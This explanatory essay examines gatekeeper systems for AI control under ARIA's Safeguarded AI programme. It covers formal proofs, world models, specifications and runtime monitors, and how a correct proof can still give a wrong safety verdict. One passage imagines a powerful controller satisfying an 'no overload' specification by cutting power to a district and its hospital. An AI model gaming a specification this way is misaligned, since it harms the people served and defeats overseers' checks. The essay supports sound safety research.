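# Trust in AI safety guarantees: when a formal proof carries more authority than its assumptions justify

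## What does a gatekeeper's guarantee say?

In AI safety, a gatekeeper is a system that checks the actions another AI proposes and allows only those it can show to be safe. Its advocates want a mathematical proof that an action will do no harm, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it will. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a plan to build a gatekeeper for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. The general framework behind the plan, called guaranteed safe AI, comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024).

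A gatekeeper's guarantee is always conditional. It holds if the world behaves as a mathematical model describes, and if a written definition of safety captures what people mean by the word. Mathematics can establish what follows from these conditions but not whether they are true, which is the source of much of the difficulty in trusting such guarantees.

### Testing and proving

The underlying technique is formal verification, which computer scientists developed for software and chips. Suppose a programmer writes a routine that returns the larger of two whole numbers. A tester tries it on 3 and 7, 7 and 3, some negative numbers and a tie, and gets the right answer each time. If each number takes 64 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs, so the tester has checked practically none of them.

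Someone who wants to verify the routine begins by writing down what it must do: the result is at least as large as each input, and it is one of the inputs. Then comes an argument from the text of the program. Either the first number is at least as large as the second, in which case the program returns the first, or it is smaller, in which case the program returns the second. There are no other cases, so the argument covers every pair at once. (The clause about the result being one of the inputs is easy to forget. Without it, a program that always returned the largest number the machine can hold would pass, with a flawless proof.)

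The proof for a serious program can run to many thousands of steps, and a computer checks it. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to confirming that a needle is a needle after someone else has searched the haystack, and they estimate that a basic proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. This difference in difficulty makes gatekeepers conceivable, because a powerful but untrusted AI can search for the proof and a small program that people have read line by line can check whether it is valid. The proof or other checkable evidence that the AI supplies is called the certificate.

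Tests give much weaker support. Dalrymple points out that a test can establish that a dangerous behaviour exists, but finding none is very little evidence about the prompts nobody tried. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got round its safety precautions within a day. ARIA said in an interview about the programme, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that a proof has to establish correctness in all cases, while a test suite covers only the cases in it.

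A proof that covers "all cases" still depends on its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. That record would no longer be good evidence of a low failure rate if human drivers later learned to drive more aggressively around such cars. A proof about the car would also need some assumption about how those drivers behave, and it would fail for the same reason.

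### The three parts

Whether an AI's action is harmful depends on its effects in the world, whereas a sorting program is correct or incorrect regardless of what happens outside the computer. So the framework needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. It also needs a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which establishes whether the AI meets the specification within the world model.

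Suppose an AI controls a power grid, deciding from hour to hour how much each generator and battery supplies. Its certificate guarantees that the chance of an overload is at most one in a million per day, provided demand forecasts are never more than 5% off. The setting is fairly realistic, since ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an August 2024 call for proposals, listed real-time power dispatch among the uses the agency was considering.

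The specification here is the sentence about overloads. The world model covers the lines, the generators, the rate at which equipment fails, and demand. Demand depends on what millions of people do with their kettles, and nobody can model that precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues have a way round this, which they call nondeterminism: the model specifies a whole set of possible behaviours, without saying which is likelier, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every one of them. The 5% band works like that. If f(t) is the forecast for time t and d(t) the actual demand, the certificate amounts to this:

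for every demand path d with |d(t) − f(t)| ≤ 0.05 · f(t) throughout the day, P(overload that day) ≤ 10^-6.

The remaining one-in-a-million chance comes from things the model treats as random, such as equipment failures. Engineers call a model a sound overapproximation when the behaviours it allows include everything the real system can do. The grid model meets this definition only if real demand always stays inside the band.

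The paper ranks both world models and specifications by quality. At the bottom of the scale for world models, assumptions about the world are left implicit in the training data. Above that are black-box simulators, then causal models that human experts have fully audited, then models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law. The top level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Engineers can reach high on this scale for a sensor, but the authors do not expect the same rigour for social phenomena, and a grid involves both. The scale for specifications runs from none at all, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. "No overload" is one of the limited properties, but "no harm" is harder to specify because people disagree about what counts as harm.

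A critic can object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The paper's best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where a regulator or anyone else can challenge them. That is a good argument for gatekeepers over less explicit methods, though it depends on somebody reading what has been written down.

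### One decision, step by step

Suppose the grid's AI submits a plan each evening for the following day.

1. The AI proposes a schedule, together with a candidate proof that the schedule keeps the chance of overload under the limit.
2. The verifier checks the proof against the world model and the specification. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April of that year, the agency described the aim as rejecting any action or plan whose estimated probability of breaking the specification exceeds a threshold. Here the threshold is one in a million.
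3. If the best available bound is four in ten million, the plan passes. If the plan leans heavily on one old transmission line and the best bound is three in a million, the gatekeeper blocks it, and the AI can try again.
4. If no plan has passed by midnight, a fallback takes over. A grid cannot do nothing, any more than a moving car can switch off its steering. ARIA's design therefore includes a backup policy that performs less well but carries stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations. On the grid that might mean running extra generators all day, at some expense.

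A gatekeeper blocks a plan when the verifier fails to establish that it is safe. This can happen because the plan is bad or because the proof was too hard to find, so a blocked plan is not necessarily dangerous. Putting the burden of proof on the AI is meant to block the plan in either case.

The plan passes, but at four the next afternoon a heatwave pushes demand 6% above forecast. The proof is still valid, but its assumptions no longer hold, so the grid is running without a guarantee. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the world still behaves as the model assumes, and can hand control to the backup if it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring and backup systems, but do not require either for a system to be called guaranteed safe.

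### What counts as guaranteed

Their definition has three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximates them conservatively.

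Only the requirement on the verifier is purely mathematical. The public, which lives with the blackouts, should decide whether one overload in a million days is tolerable. Whether the model covers every relevant effect depends on the actual grid, and the proof assumes that it does. That requirement is extremely demanding, because "all potential future effects" includes ordinary ones, such as a line heating up, and also how factories might shift their working hours once the AI starts changing prices. If the modellers leave that out, nothing in the proof will show the omission.

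The paper's appendix gives the formal definition. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m). For the grid, this number could be the worst-case daily probability of overload. The verifier V computes or estimates the number, and the system qualifies if V(π, m) falls in a permissible set, here everything from 0 to 10^-6. These are all mathematical objects, and the physical grid is not an input to any of the functions. It affects the result only through the people who built m and judged it good enough, which is why Dalrymple insisted that teams of humans audit the models and called the models a "root of trust".

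"Guarantee" also covers more than the word suggests. The strongest kind is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification, relative to the model. Next comes a sound upper bound, which means that the true probability of a violation, again within the model, is no higher than the stated figure. The definition also allows an estimate of such a bound, provided the estimate converges on the right value as computing time grows. For the grid, the same green light on a control-room screen could mean "an overload cannot happen", "the chance is provably at most one in a million" or "our current estimate of the ceiling is one in a million".

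The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and says strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where a finite amount of computing yields a known margin of error. When Dalrymple revised the plan for ARIA, he included level 7 because ARIA did not want to exclude promising approaches. A level 7 method combines a targeted search for failures with a guarantee of eventually covering every case, but until then it gives no figure for how much remains uncovered. A buyer who hears "quantitative safety guarantee" probably does not expect it to include level 7.

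### Trust in the proof, the model and the issuer

A grid operator who receives the certificate may doubt whether the bound follows from the premises, or whether demand will stay within 5% of forecast, as the model assumes. Re-running the checker can answer the first question with near certainty. Logic can't answer the second. For that, the operator needs past forecasts, past demand, and someone who knows how heatwaves affect air conditioning use.

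The remaining doubt is whether the body that issues the certificate examined the controller now running, rather than last year's version, and whether it reported all the conditions. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan, treats this as an open research problem. A party that did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question, and a proof that no regulator or customer will act on has little practical worth. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Confidence in the proof may therefore rise a great deal without any reason for confidence in the model to change.

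An operator who acts on the verdict "safe to run" without looking into any of this may still be behaving sensibly, and philosophers have set out when. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority's directive replaces considerations people would otherwise have weighed, rather than adding one more. He held this to be legitimate when people comply better with the reasons they already have by following the directive than by following their own judgement. Linda Zagzebski extended the account from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons on the question, and deferring is justified if the person can conscientiously judge that it is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone.

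A source has epistemic authority when people adopt its verdict in place of their own assessment. Raz and Zagzebski had people and institutions in mind, but the idea fits a gatekeeper well enough, because the operator stops asking whether tomorrow's schedule is safe once the gatekeeper has passed it. On Raz's account, a source can deserve deference on one subject but not on a neighbouring one. A proof checker, for example, deserves deference on whether a long derivation is valid, but not on the weather.

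Overtrust is relying on a verdict more than the evidence behind it supports. An operator can defer to every verdict without overtrusting if the evidence justifies it. For example, two operators might both run whatever the gatekeeper passes. The first works for a company that has compared ten years of forecasts with actual demand and never found a gap above 4%. The second has seen no such comparison and is overtrusting, because he assumes that a certificate with a proof in it must already account for forecast error.

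### ARIA's attempt to build one

Watching operators use a gatekeeper would be the direct way to find out how they treat it, and ARIA set out to make that possible. It publicly launched its Safeguarded AI programme on 11 April 2024, with Dalrymple as director. ARIA's announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), committed £59 million over four years and compared the assurances the programme sought to those of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple was more guarded in TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). Discussing an earlier American project that had produced a hacking-resistant drone, he said that engineers can rule out vulnerabilities only under assumptions about what an attacker can physically do to the machine.

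The plan had three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce the models and proofs, and applications in real industries. The larger hope was that a successful demonstration would help bring about worldwide agreement to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with such guarantees. The stretch goal in the ARIA call of August 2024 was for a real operator to be using the system by 2028. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a further call issued in June 2025 and named after the programme, offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning work and scheduled finished products or pilot deployments for the end of 2027.

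ARIA never made that award. It announced a change of course on 28 November 2025 and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now expected many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to pay for would arrive soon without it. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select none of the applicants.

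According to the programme page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency next dropped the planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure, which could have led to something like the grid controller. Its stated reason was that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both beneficial and harmful uses might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

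Ammann set out the new direction in a thesis in May 2026. She judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "less likely" than before and turns to making society more resilient. She plans to do this through tools that let many AI agents produce verified work at scale, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, it invites further teams to build components with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then attack those components.

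In August 2024 ARIA had steered applicants away from verified software, saying that people already believed it was possible and valuable. It noted in the same document that software suits a simplified gatekeeper in which the world model is implicit in the logic of the specification. The programme has therefore moved towards problems that involve modelling less of the world, which makes it easier to model every relevant effect, as required. That is a reasonable response to a shortage of time, but it leaves the harder case untried.

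ARIA reports no gatekeeper of the original kind in operation, and it cancelled the phases that would have produced one. In the closest project on its programme page, a team led from the start-up HASH has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains and is working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems on them. Older, related technology has a stronger record. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a formally verified core for an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But a verified kernel isn't used to assess an AI's plans or predict whether they will be safe. Without a working gatekeeper to study, evidence on overtrust has to come from verified software, automated aids that people already rely on, and the institutions that certify other dangerous technologies.

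## How can a correct proof give a wrong verdict?

A certificate leads to a safe outcome only if five conditions hold. The world model must match the world. The specification must capture the harm people want to avoid. The deployed system must be the verified one, and the proof checker must be sound. The assumptions must also remain true while the system runs. These conditions belong to the trusted base, which is everything that nobody has proved but that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean.

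A proof checker tests only whether each step follows from the ones before it, so any of the five links can fail without the checker detecting it.

### Five ways to fail

If demand on the grid one evening strays 9% from the forecast instead of the assumed 5%, the checker can't detect it, because the 5% is a premise of the proof and the checker has no connection to the meters. A mismatch between model and world that matters for safety is usually called model error.

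The specification can fail even if the model is perfect. The grid specification forbids overloads, and a controller could satisfy it by cutting off a whole district, including its hospital, shortly before the evening peak. The checker would pass this plan because it meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a simple proxy for harm can agree with people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy. A weak controller might never find this plan, but a strong one searching for the cheapest schedule that passes quite possibly would.

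The gap between the verified program and the running machine is easiest to see in small industrial controllers, the subject of *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). Say a programmer verifies a routine on the assumption that whole numbers take 32 bits, then installs it on a board where they take 16. A reading of 40,000 kilowatts no longer fits and comes out as −25,536. The proof was correct, but only for a machine with 32-bit whole numbers. *ESBMC-Arduino* adds a description of the hardware to the model, including the word width and the range of each input. It proves that, if this description is right, the model includes every state the physical device can reach. The checker can't detect the error if an engineer enters the wrong width.

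Swapped software is easier to catch, because a separate program can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed file with the one in the certificate. But this check doesn't cover the chip. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the underlying hardware.

A bug in the checker itself would be worse in principle. Imagine a checker that lets a division by zero through. Someone could then prove that 1 equals 2, and from a contradiction any statement follows, including "the grid will not overload". The faulty checker would not notice its own bug, though a second one written by other people probably would. This is also the link that engineers can do most about, because checkers are so short. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, puts the figure at 300 lines of Python. (The Python interpreter and the processor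 that run those lines are a good deal longer.)

Lastly, a model can be right when engineers build it and become wrong later. If half the households in a region replace gas boilers with heat pumps, a cold evening raises electricity demand far more than it used to. Demand may then leave a band it had stayed within for ten years. Re-running the checker on the certificate will still give the same answer, so engineers can detect the change only by measuring demand again.

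### A blackout with a valid proof

In the grid failure, forecast demand for tomorrow evening is 1,000 megawatts. The AI schedules 1,060 megawatts of supply, a 6% reserve, and the verifier shows that equipment failures will push available supply below 1,060 on at most one day in a million. The model caps demand at 1,050 megawatts, so an overload can happen only if supply falls below 1,060. The proof therefore puts the chance of an overload at one in a million at most.

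Then a cold front arrives earlier than forecast, and demand reaches 1,090 megawatts. The grid is 30 megawatts short even with every generator working, and a blackout follows. The derivation was correct, and the conditional statement it proved is still true.

The 5% assumption had a reasonable basis. Forecasts of total demand are usually good because individual surprises cancel out. If a million similar households each stray from their expected use by about 50%, independently of one another, the total strays by only about 0.05% (50% divided by the square root of a million). But a cold front raises everyone's heating use at once, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

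Forecast errors this large do happen. PJM runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, its forecast of demand at 8 a.m. on the 24th, made about 26 hours ahead, was 8.62% too low, according to a presentation by Sotkiewicz. Power Magazine reported that another operator's day-ahead forecast for the 23rd was as much as 11.6% too low.

The storm also coincided with unprecedented power station failures. Some operators in the southeast had to cut power to customers, by more than 5,000 megawatts in total, though not all at once. The imaginary certificate assumes that equipment failures are random and unrelated to demand. When a storm freezes equipment while people turn up their heating, the proof's assumptions about supply are wrong as well as those about demand.

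The careful operator, whose company had checked ten years of forecasts, would still have had the same blackout, but with much more excuse than an operator who had looked only at the average error. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses", so it is inappropriate to judge demand forecasts by averages.

### When safety in the model carries over

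There is a precise condition under which a proof about a model does tell people something about the world. Let R be the set of everything the real grid could do under tomorrow's schedule, M the set of everything the model allows, and S the set of behaviours that satisfy the specification. The verifier establishes that

M ⊆ S,

meaning that every behaviour in the model is safe. Suppose it is also true that

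R ⊆ M,

meaning that every real behaviour is among the model's behaviours. Then R ⊆ S. Take anything the real grid might do: it is in M, and everything in M is safe. A model that satisfies R ⊆ M is a sound overapproximation. The argument works for probabilities too. The verifier's bound covers the worst case among all the behaviours the model allows, so if the real one is among them, the real probability can't be higher.

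For a system that changes over time, modellers can require the inclusion to hold one step at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues define this roughly as follows. Modellers describe the real grid's starting state in the model's coarser vocabulary and run the model for an hour. They also let the real grid run for an hour from that state and describe its new state in the same vocabulary. That description must be among the outcomes the model allows. If this is true for every starting state, repeating the argument 24 times covers the day. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) proves a theorem of this kind for systems whose equations are unknown: if every path through the abstraction has a certain property, the real trajectory has it too.

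The inclusion is also necessary, in the sense that without it at least one proof about the model will mislead. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes it as necessary and sufficient for carrying safety properties from a model to the system it represents. If the real grid can do something the model rules out, then "this never happens" is provable in the model but false of the grid. That proof may not be one anybody cares about, however. Demand 5.5% above forecast lies outside the model but is still covered by the 6% reserve, whereas demand 9% above forecast exceeds the reserve too.

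### Why the inclusion is an empirical claim

A verifier can reason about all of M because M is a mathematical object, but R is whatever the grid and several million people will do. To prove R ⊆ M, someone would need a complete mathematical description of R, which would be another model, and the same question would arise about that one. Engineers can, however, compare M with measurements. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* states that with finitely many samples, engineers can check the inclusion for those samples, but it can "not be proven in general".

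Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) show how this works in practice in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They start from an ordinary model of a car's brakes, which gives a single prediction, and add uncertain terms to its equations. They then compute the smallest amount of uncertainty that makes the model's range of predictions enclose every recorded measurement. They ran eight braking tests on a test bench at various temperatures, with the brake disc dry, wet or corroded. The predictions of a model fitted to six of the tests also enclosed the measurements from the two they had held back.

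From such a fit they derive a statistical guarantee. If p is the number of quantities fitted and n the number of test cases, then

expected chance that the model encloses a new case ≥ 1 − p / (n + 1).

For the grid, the only fitted quantity is the width of the band, and ten years of records give about 3,650 days. The chance that the next day falls outside the band is then at most about 1 in 3,651, or one day in ten years. That is respectable, but nowhere near one in a million. The next section, on numerical confidence, covers how to combine the two figures.

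Even this weaker guarantee holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that reordering them all would not change how likely the data are. A winter after the heat pumps are installed is not exchangeable with the winters before. Lützow and colleagues say that eight tests are too few for a practically useful guarantee, and all eight used the same brake-pressure command. After a design change, they offer no statistical guarantee until new measurements come in. In the meantime, an engineer can widen the model by a margin based on judgement.

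Specialists are careful to distinguish all possible conditions from the conditions a model allows, but summaries leave this distinction out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes formal verification as guaranteeing that certain security properties hold "under all possible conditions". Accurate wording would be "under all conditions the model allows". The agenda does add that verification can't eliminate every risk.

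### Why not just widen the model?

If 5% is doubtful, the modellers could assume 10% or 20%. That would enlarge M, making R ⊆ M easier to believe but M ⊆ S harder to prove, because the verifier would have to show that more behaviours are safe.

On the grid, widening the band of demand that the model allows costs money. A 10% band would still have been too narrow for the forecast that was 11.6% out. A 20% band would have covered it, but it means paying for generators that stand idle nearly every day of the year. If the modellers drop the limit altogether, the model is certain to include actual demand, but no schedule can ever pass, because the model always allows demand higher than the capacity the AI proposes.

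Self-driving cars have the same problem. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, with a one-second reaction time and brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second each second. It travels 30 metres before it starts braking and another 75 before it stops. If the car in front might stop dead, the safe gap is 105 metres. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8 metres per second each second, it takes about 56 metres to stop, so a gap of about 49 metres is enough. This assumption about the other driver more than halves the safe gap. If other cars might also swerve across or reverse at full speed, no gap is enough to make driving safe.

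*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed rules that rely on other road users behaving within reasonable limits. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later account of those rules, states that ensuring future safety is impossible without assumptions about the other vehicles.

Covering more of the real system's behaviour also takes more computation. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes this trade-off, in which the model needs more parameters and becomes larger and harder to verify. Crude methods also widen a model by accident. If x is somewhere between 0 and 1, a simple interval calculator works out x − x by subtracting the largest possible value from the smallest and the smallest from the largest. This gives a range of −1 to 1, although the true answer is always 0. Better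 methods keep track of the fact that both x's are the same number, but they need more computing. Even a better verifier won't help if the model itself allows unlimited demand.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, says he likes formal verification. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that the world model, specification and verifier in guaranteed safe AI don't solve the problem, and that they have "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather its proponents spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

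Andrew Dickson starts from the claim that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the descent, or even a defective transistor in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so flawless software would still leave the other 80%. He expected living things to be harder still. To predict whether a new virus is dangerous, he argued, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body over years, and in 2022 the leading work had simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

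Ammann replied that this confuses exactness with accuracy. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is inexact, but if the prediction is true, it can support a proof. Similarly, proving that a virus can't infect people doesn't require predicting how often a patient will cough. She suggested it would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This test is an overapproximation, which means it treats some harmless things as dangerous in order not to miss any dangerous ones. She accepts that it would also block some useful gene therapies.

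This answers Dickson's demand for a full simulation. A sound model can leave out nearly everything, as the grid model leaves out every individual kettle. But this doesn't explain how anyone would know that the model is sound. The virus test assumes that harm requires a virus to enter a human cell through those surface proteins. A sequence that codes for a bacterial toxin, or for a disease of wheat, could pass the test and still do great damage. Someone has to think of those cases, which is much the same work as the threat modelling Hatfield-Dodds prefers.

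Ammann also takes up the original paper's point that people can audit a world model's assumptions. The grid example supports her fairly well. "Demand stays within 5% of forecast" is a short sentence, and an auditor who looked up December 2022 would find that it was false for at least two operators. That is much easier than auditing the billions of numbers inside a neural network, so moving the difficulty can be very useful if it ends up where people can inspect it. Audits are less good at catching omissions. An auditor can dispute a stated figure, but she needs her own knowledge of power stations to notice that the model doesn't link cold weather to generator failures.

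She points out that every other safety method also rests on assumptions, which answers anyone who rejects world models merely for containing them. But it doesn't show that all these assumptions are equally likely to be true, or that people will remember them equally well. A test report of "no failures in 10,000 trials" leaves readers wondering about the next trial. "Proved safe" may not prompt the same thought, and experiments would be needed to find out whether it does.

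Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the worst scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is only partly convincing. An attacker needs to predict only one route to the goal, whereas a sound model has to include every route. An AI might also predict the world very well without anyone being able to extract a model that people could read.

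The two sides agree more about where the approach applies than their tone suggests. Ammann says it suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, and doesn't suit chatbots. She includes electrical grids among the suitable fields, and human behaviour only where something like the law of large numbers smooths it out. In the cold front case, that smoothing fails in a field she considers suitable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda, lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction worth pursuing and says that they "remain challenging to construct".

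### A model that is good enough for table tennis

Ammann's example of a successful abstraction is a table-tennis robot whose control policies Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, but she points out that adding a few springs to the model approximated it well enough for the robot to beat most people.

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that represents the paddle's rubber with two sprung and damped joints (Ammann mentions three springs). The joint settings that matched real balls with underspin were quite different from those that matched topspin, so the simulator switches between them according to the incoming ball's spin. Even so, the robot's skills typically returned more than 80% of balls in simulation but fewer on a real table, often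 because the ball landed just past the edge. The robot won 13 of 29 matches, including every match against beginners and none against the most advanced players.

This is a good result for table tennis, and *From Hitter to Player* (2026) cites a later *Nature* paper by Dürr and colleagues on a robot that outplays elite players. But the model of the rubber is not a sound overapproximation. Ammann says it has no certified error bound. D'Ambrosio and colleagues chose its settings because they worked, and nobody showed that every real bounce falls within a stated distance of a simulated one. After a bad bounce, the robot loses a point and plays on. A gatekeeper for a power grid has to be right even on the worst evening of the decade, and a model that is right only about most evenings can't support a proof that the gatekeeper will be.

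### Is monitoring pointless if there is a guarantee?

Ammann adds that a runtime monitor could detect when real bounces differ from the model and switch to a backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a ...".

Whether he is right depends on what the certificate guarantees. It establishes only that the grid is safe *if* demand stays in the band. A monitor that measures demand checks that condition, which is the one thing the proof leaves open. The monitor would be redundant if the proof showed that the grid could not overload whatever happened. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), on the mathematics of machines controlled by software, describes a method based on this idea, called ModelPlex. Monitors test during operation whether the machine's observed behaviour fits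 the safety-critical part of the model, and the method combines the results with the earlier proof.

So the objection fails logically, and monitoring works well with a conditional guarantee. But monitoring does not make the guarantee unconditional. In the grid example, the alarm goes off when demand passes 5% above forecast, and the reserve runs out at 6%. If demand is rising by 1% of the forecast every ten minutes, the backup has ten minutes to act, which is too short for a generator that needs half an hour to start. To guarantee that the alarm will always come in time, the modellers must assume a limit on how fast demand can rise, and a storm can break that assumption too.

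The objection is right about the language. Anyone who plans for a monitor has accepted that the model may be wrong, but the word "guarantee" doesn't convey this. In an online discussion of *proveably safe self driving cars*, one participant suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", and the post's author liked the idea enough to change the post's title. Another participant, who had given similar advice when the original term was coined, agreed but noted that the longer name "isn't very short and catchy".

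## How much confidence should a certificate give?

The grid's certificate puts the chance of an overload at no more than one in a million per day, provided its assumptions hold. Someone deciding whether to rely on it needs to know the overall chance of an overload, which also depends on how likely the assumptions are to be wrong and how likely an overload would be if they were.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

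Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to combine these numbers. They were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, for which experts sometimes calculate extremely small probabilities. Harm can occur when the argument for safety is sound or when it is flawed. These cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(harm) = P(harm and sound) + P(harm and flawed).

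The chance of two things both being true is the chance of one, multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. So

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) · P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) · P(flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The certificate supplies only P(harm | sound), which is 10^-6 per day. Suppose engineers see a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters, and expect a grid run on a wrong model to overload on 1% of days. Then

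P(overload) = 10^-6 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1.01 × 10^-4.

The total, about 10^-4, is about a hundred times the certified figure, and model error accounts for 99% of it. A stronger proof would therefore hardly help. The total would still be about 10^-4 if the verifier lowered its bound to one in a billion, whereas halving the doubt about the model would nearly halve it.

When the calculated risk is already close to zero, nearly any allowance for error raises the estimate, because it has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues agree that extra uncertainty could lower the estimate for an ordinary probability.

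The 1% is invented, but it isn't outlandish. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also contain serious errors and never be retracted. To locate errors, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

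Formal verification mainly helps with the calculations. If each step of a 30-step hand-written argument has a one in 1,000 chance of a slip, which Ord and colleagues consider a reasonable rate for simple calculations, the chance of at least one slip is about 3%. With a further 1% chance that the model is wrong and a 0.1% chance that the theory is wrong, the whole argument has roughly a 4% chance of being flawed. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all of the 3%, but even a perfect checker can't reduce the remaining 1.1% or so, which comes from the model and the theory.

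Physicists have had this problem too. A safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, drew on a calculation that put the risk of one kind of Earth-destroying disaster below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The corrected risk was even lower, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody had known that during those five years.

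*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of even smaller odds, below 10^-40, that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, Europe's largest accelerator, would cause a disaster. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the useful question is how likely the physics behind the figure is to be wrong.

The same sum combines the grid's proof with the statistical guarantee from ten years of forecasts, which put the chance of demand leaving the 5% band on a new day at no more than 1 in 3,651. Even if every such day ended in an overload, the total chance of an overload would be at most 10^-6 + 1/3,651, or about 2.7 × 10^-4. This bound uses measurements instead of a guess, but it covers only errors about demand, and only while new days resemble the old ones.

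### What a year without overloads proves

A wrong model stays wrong from one day to the next, so experience can reveal it. Suppose the grid runs for 365 days without an overload. A correct model would almost certainly produce a clean year. A wrong one that fails on 1% of days would do so with probability 0.99^365, which is about 2.6%. The revised chance that the model is wrong is therefore

(0.01 × 0.026) / (0.01 × 0.026 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.03%.

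But if a wrong model fails on only 0.01% of days, it has a 96% chance of a clean year too. A clean year then lowers the doubt only from 1% to about 0.96%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take more than sixty clean years.

A model that fails so rarely also does less damage, so the overall risk depends on both numbers. The table includes the certified failure rate of one in a million.

| Days on which a wrong model fails | Chance the model is wrong after a clean year | Daily risk before | Daily risk after |
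|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 3.6 × 10^-6 |
| 0.27% | 0.37% | 2.8 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 0.01% | 0.96% | 2.0 × 10^-6 | 2.0 × 10^-6 |

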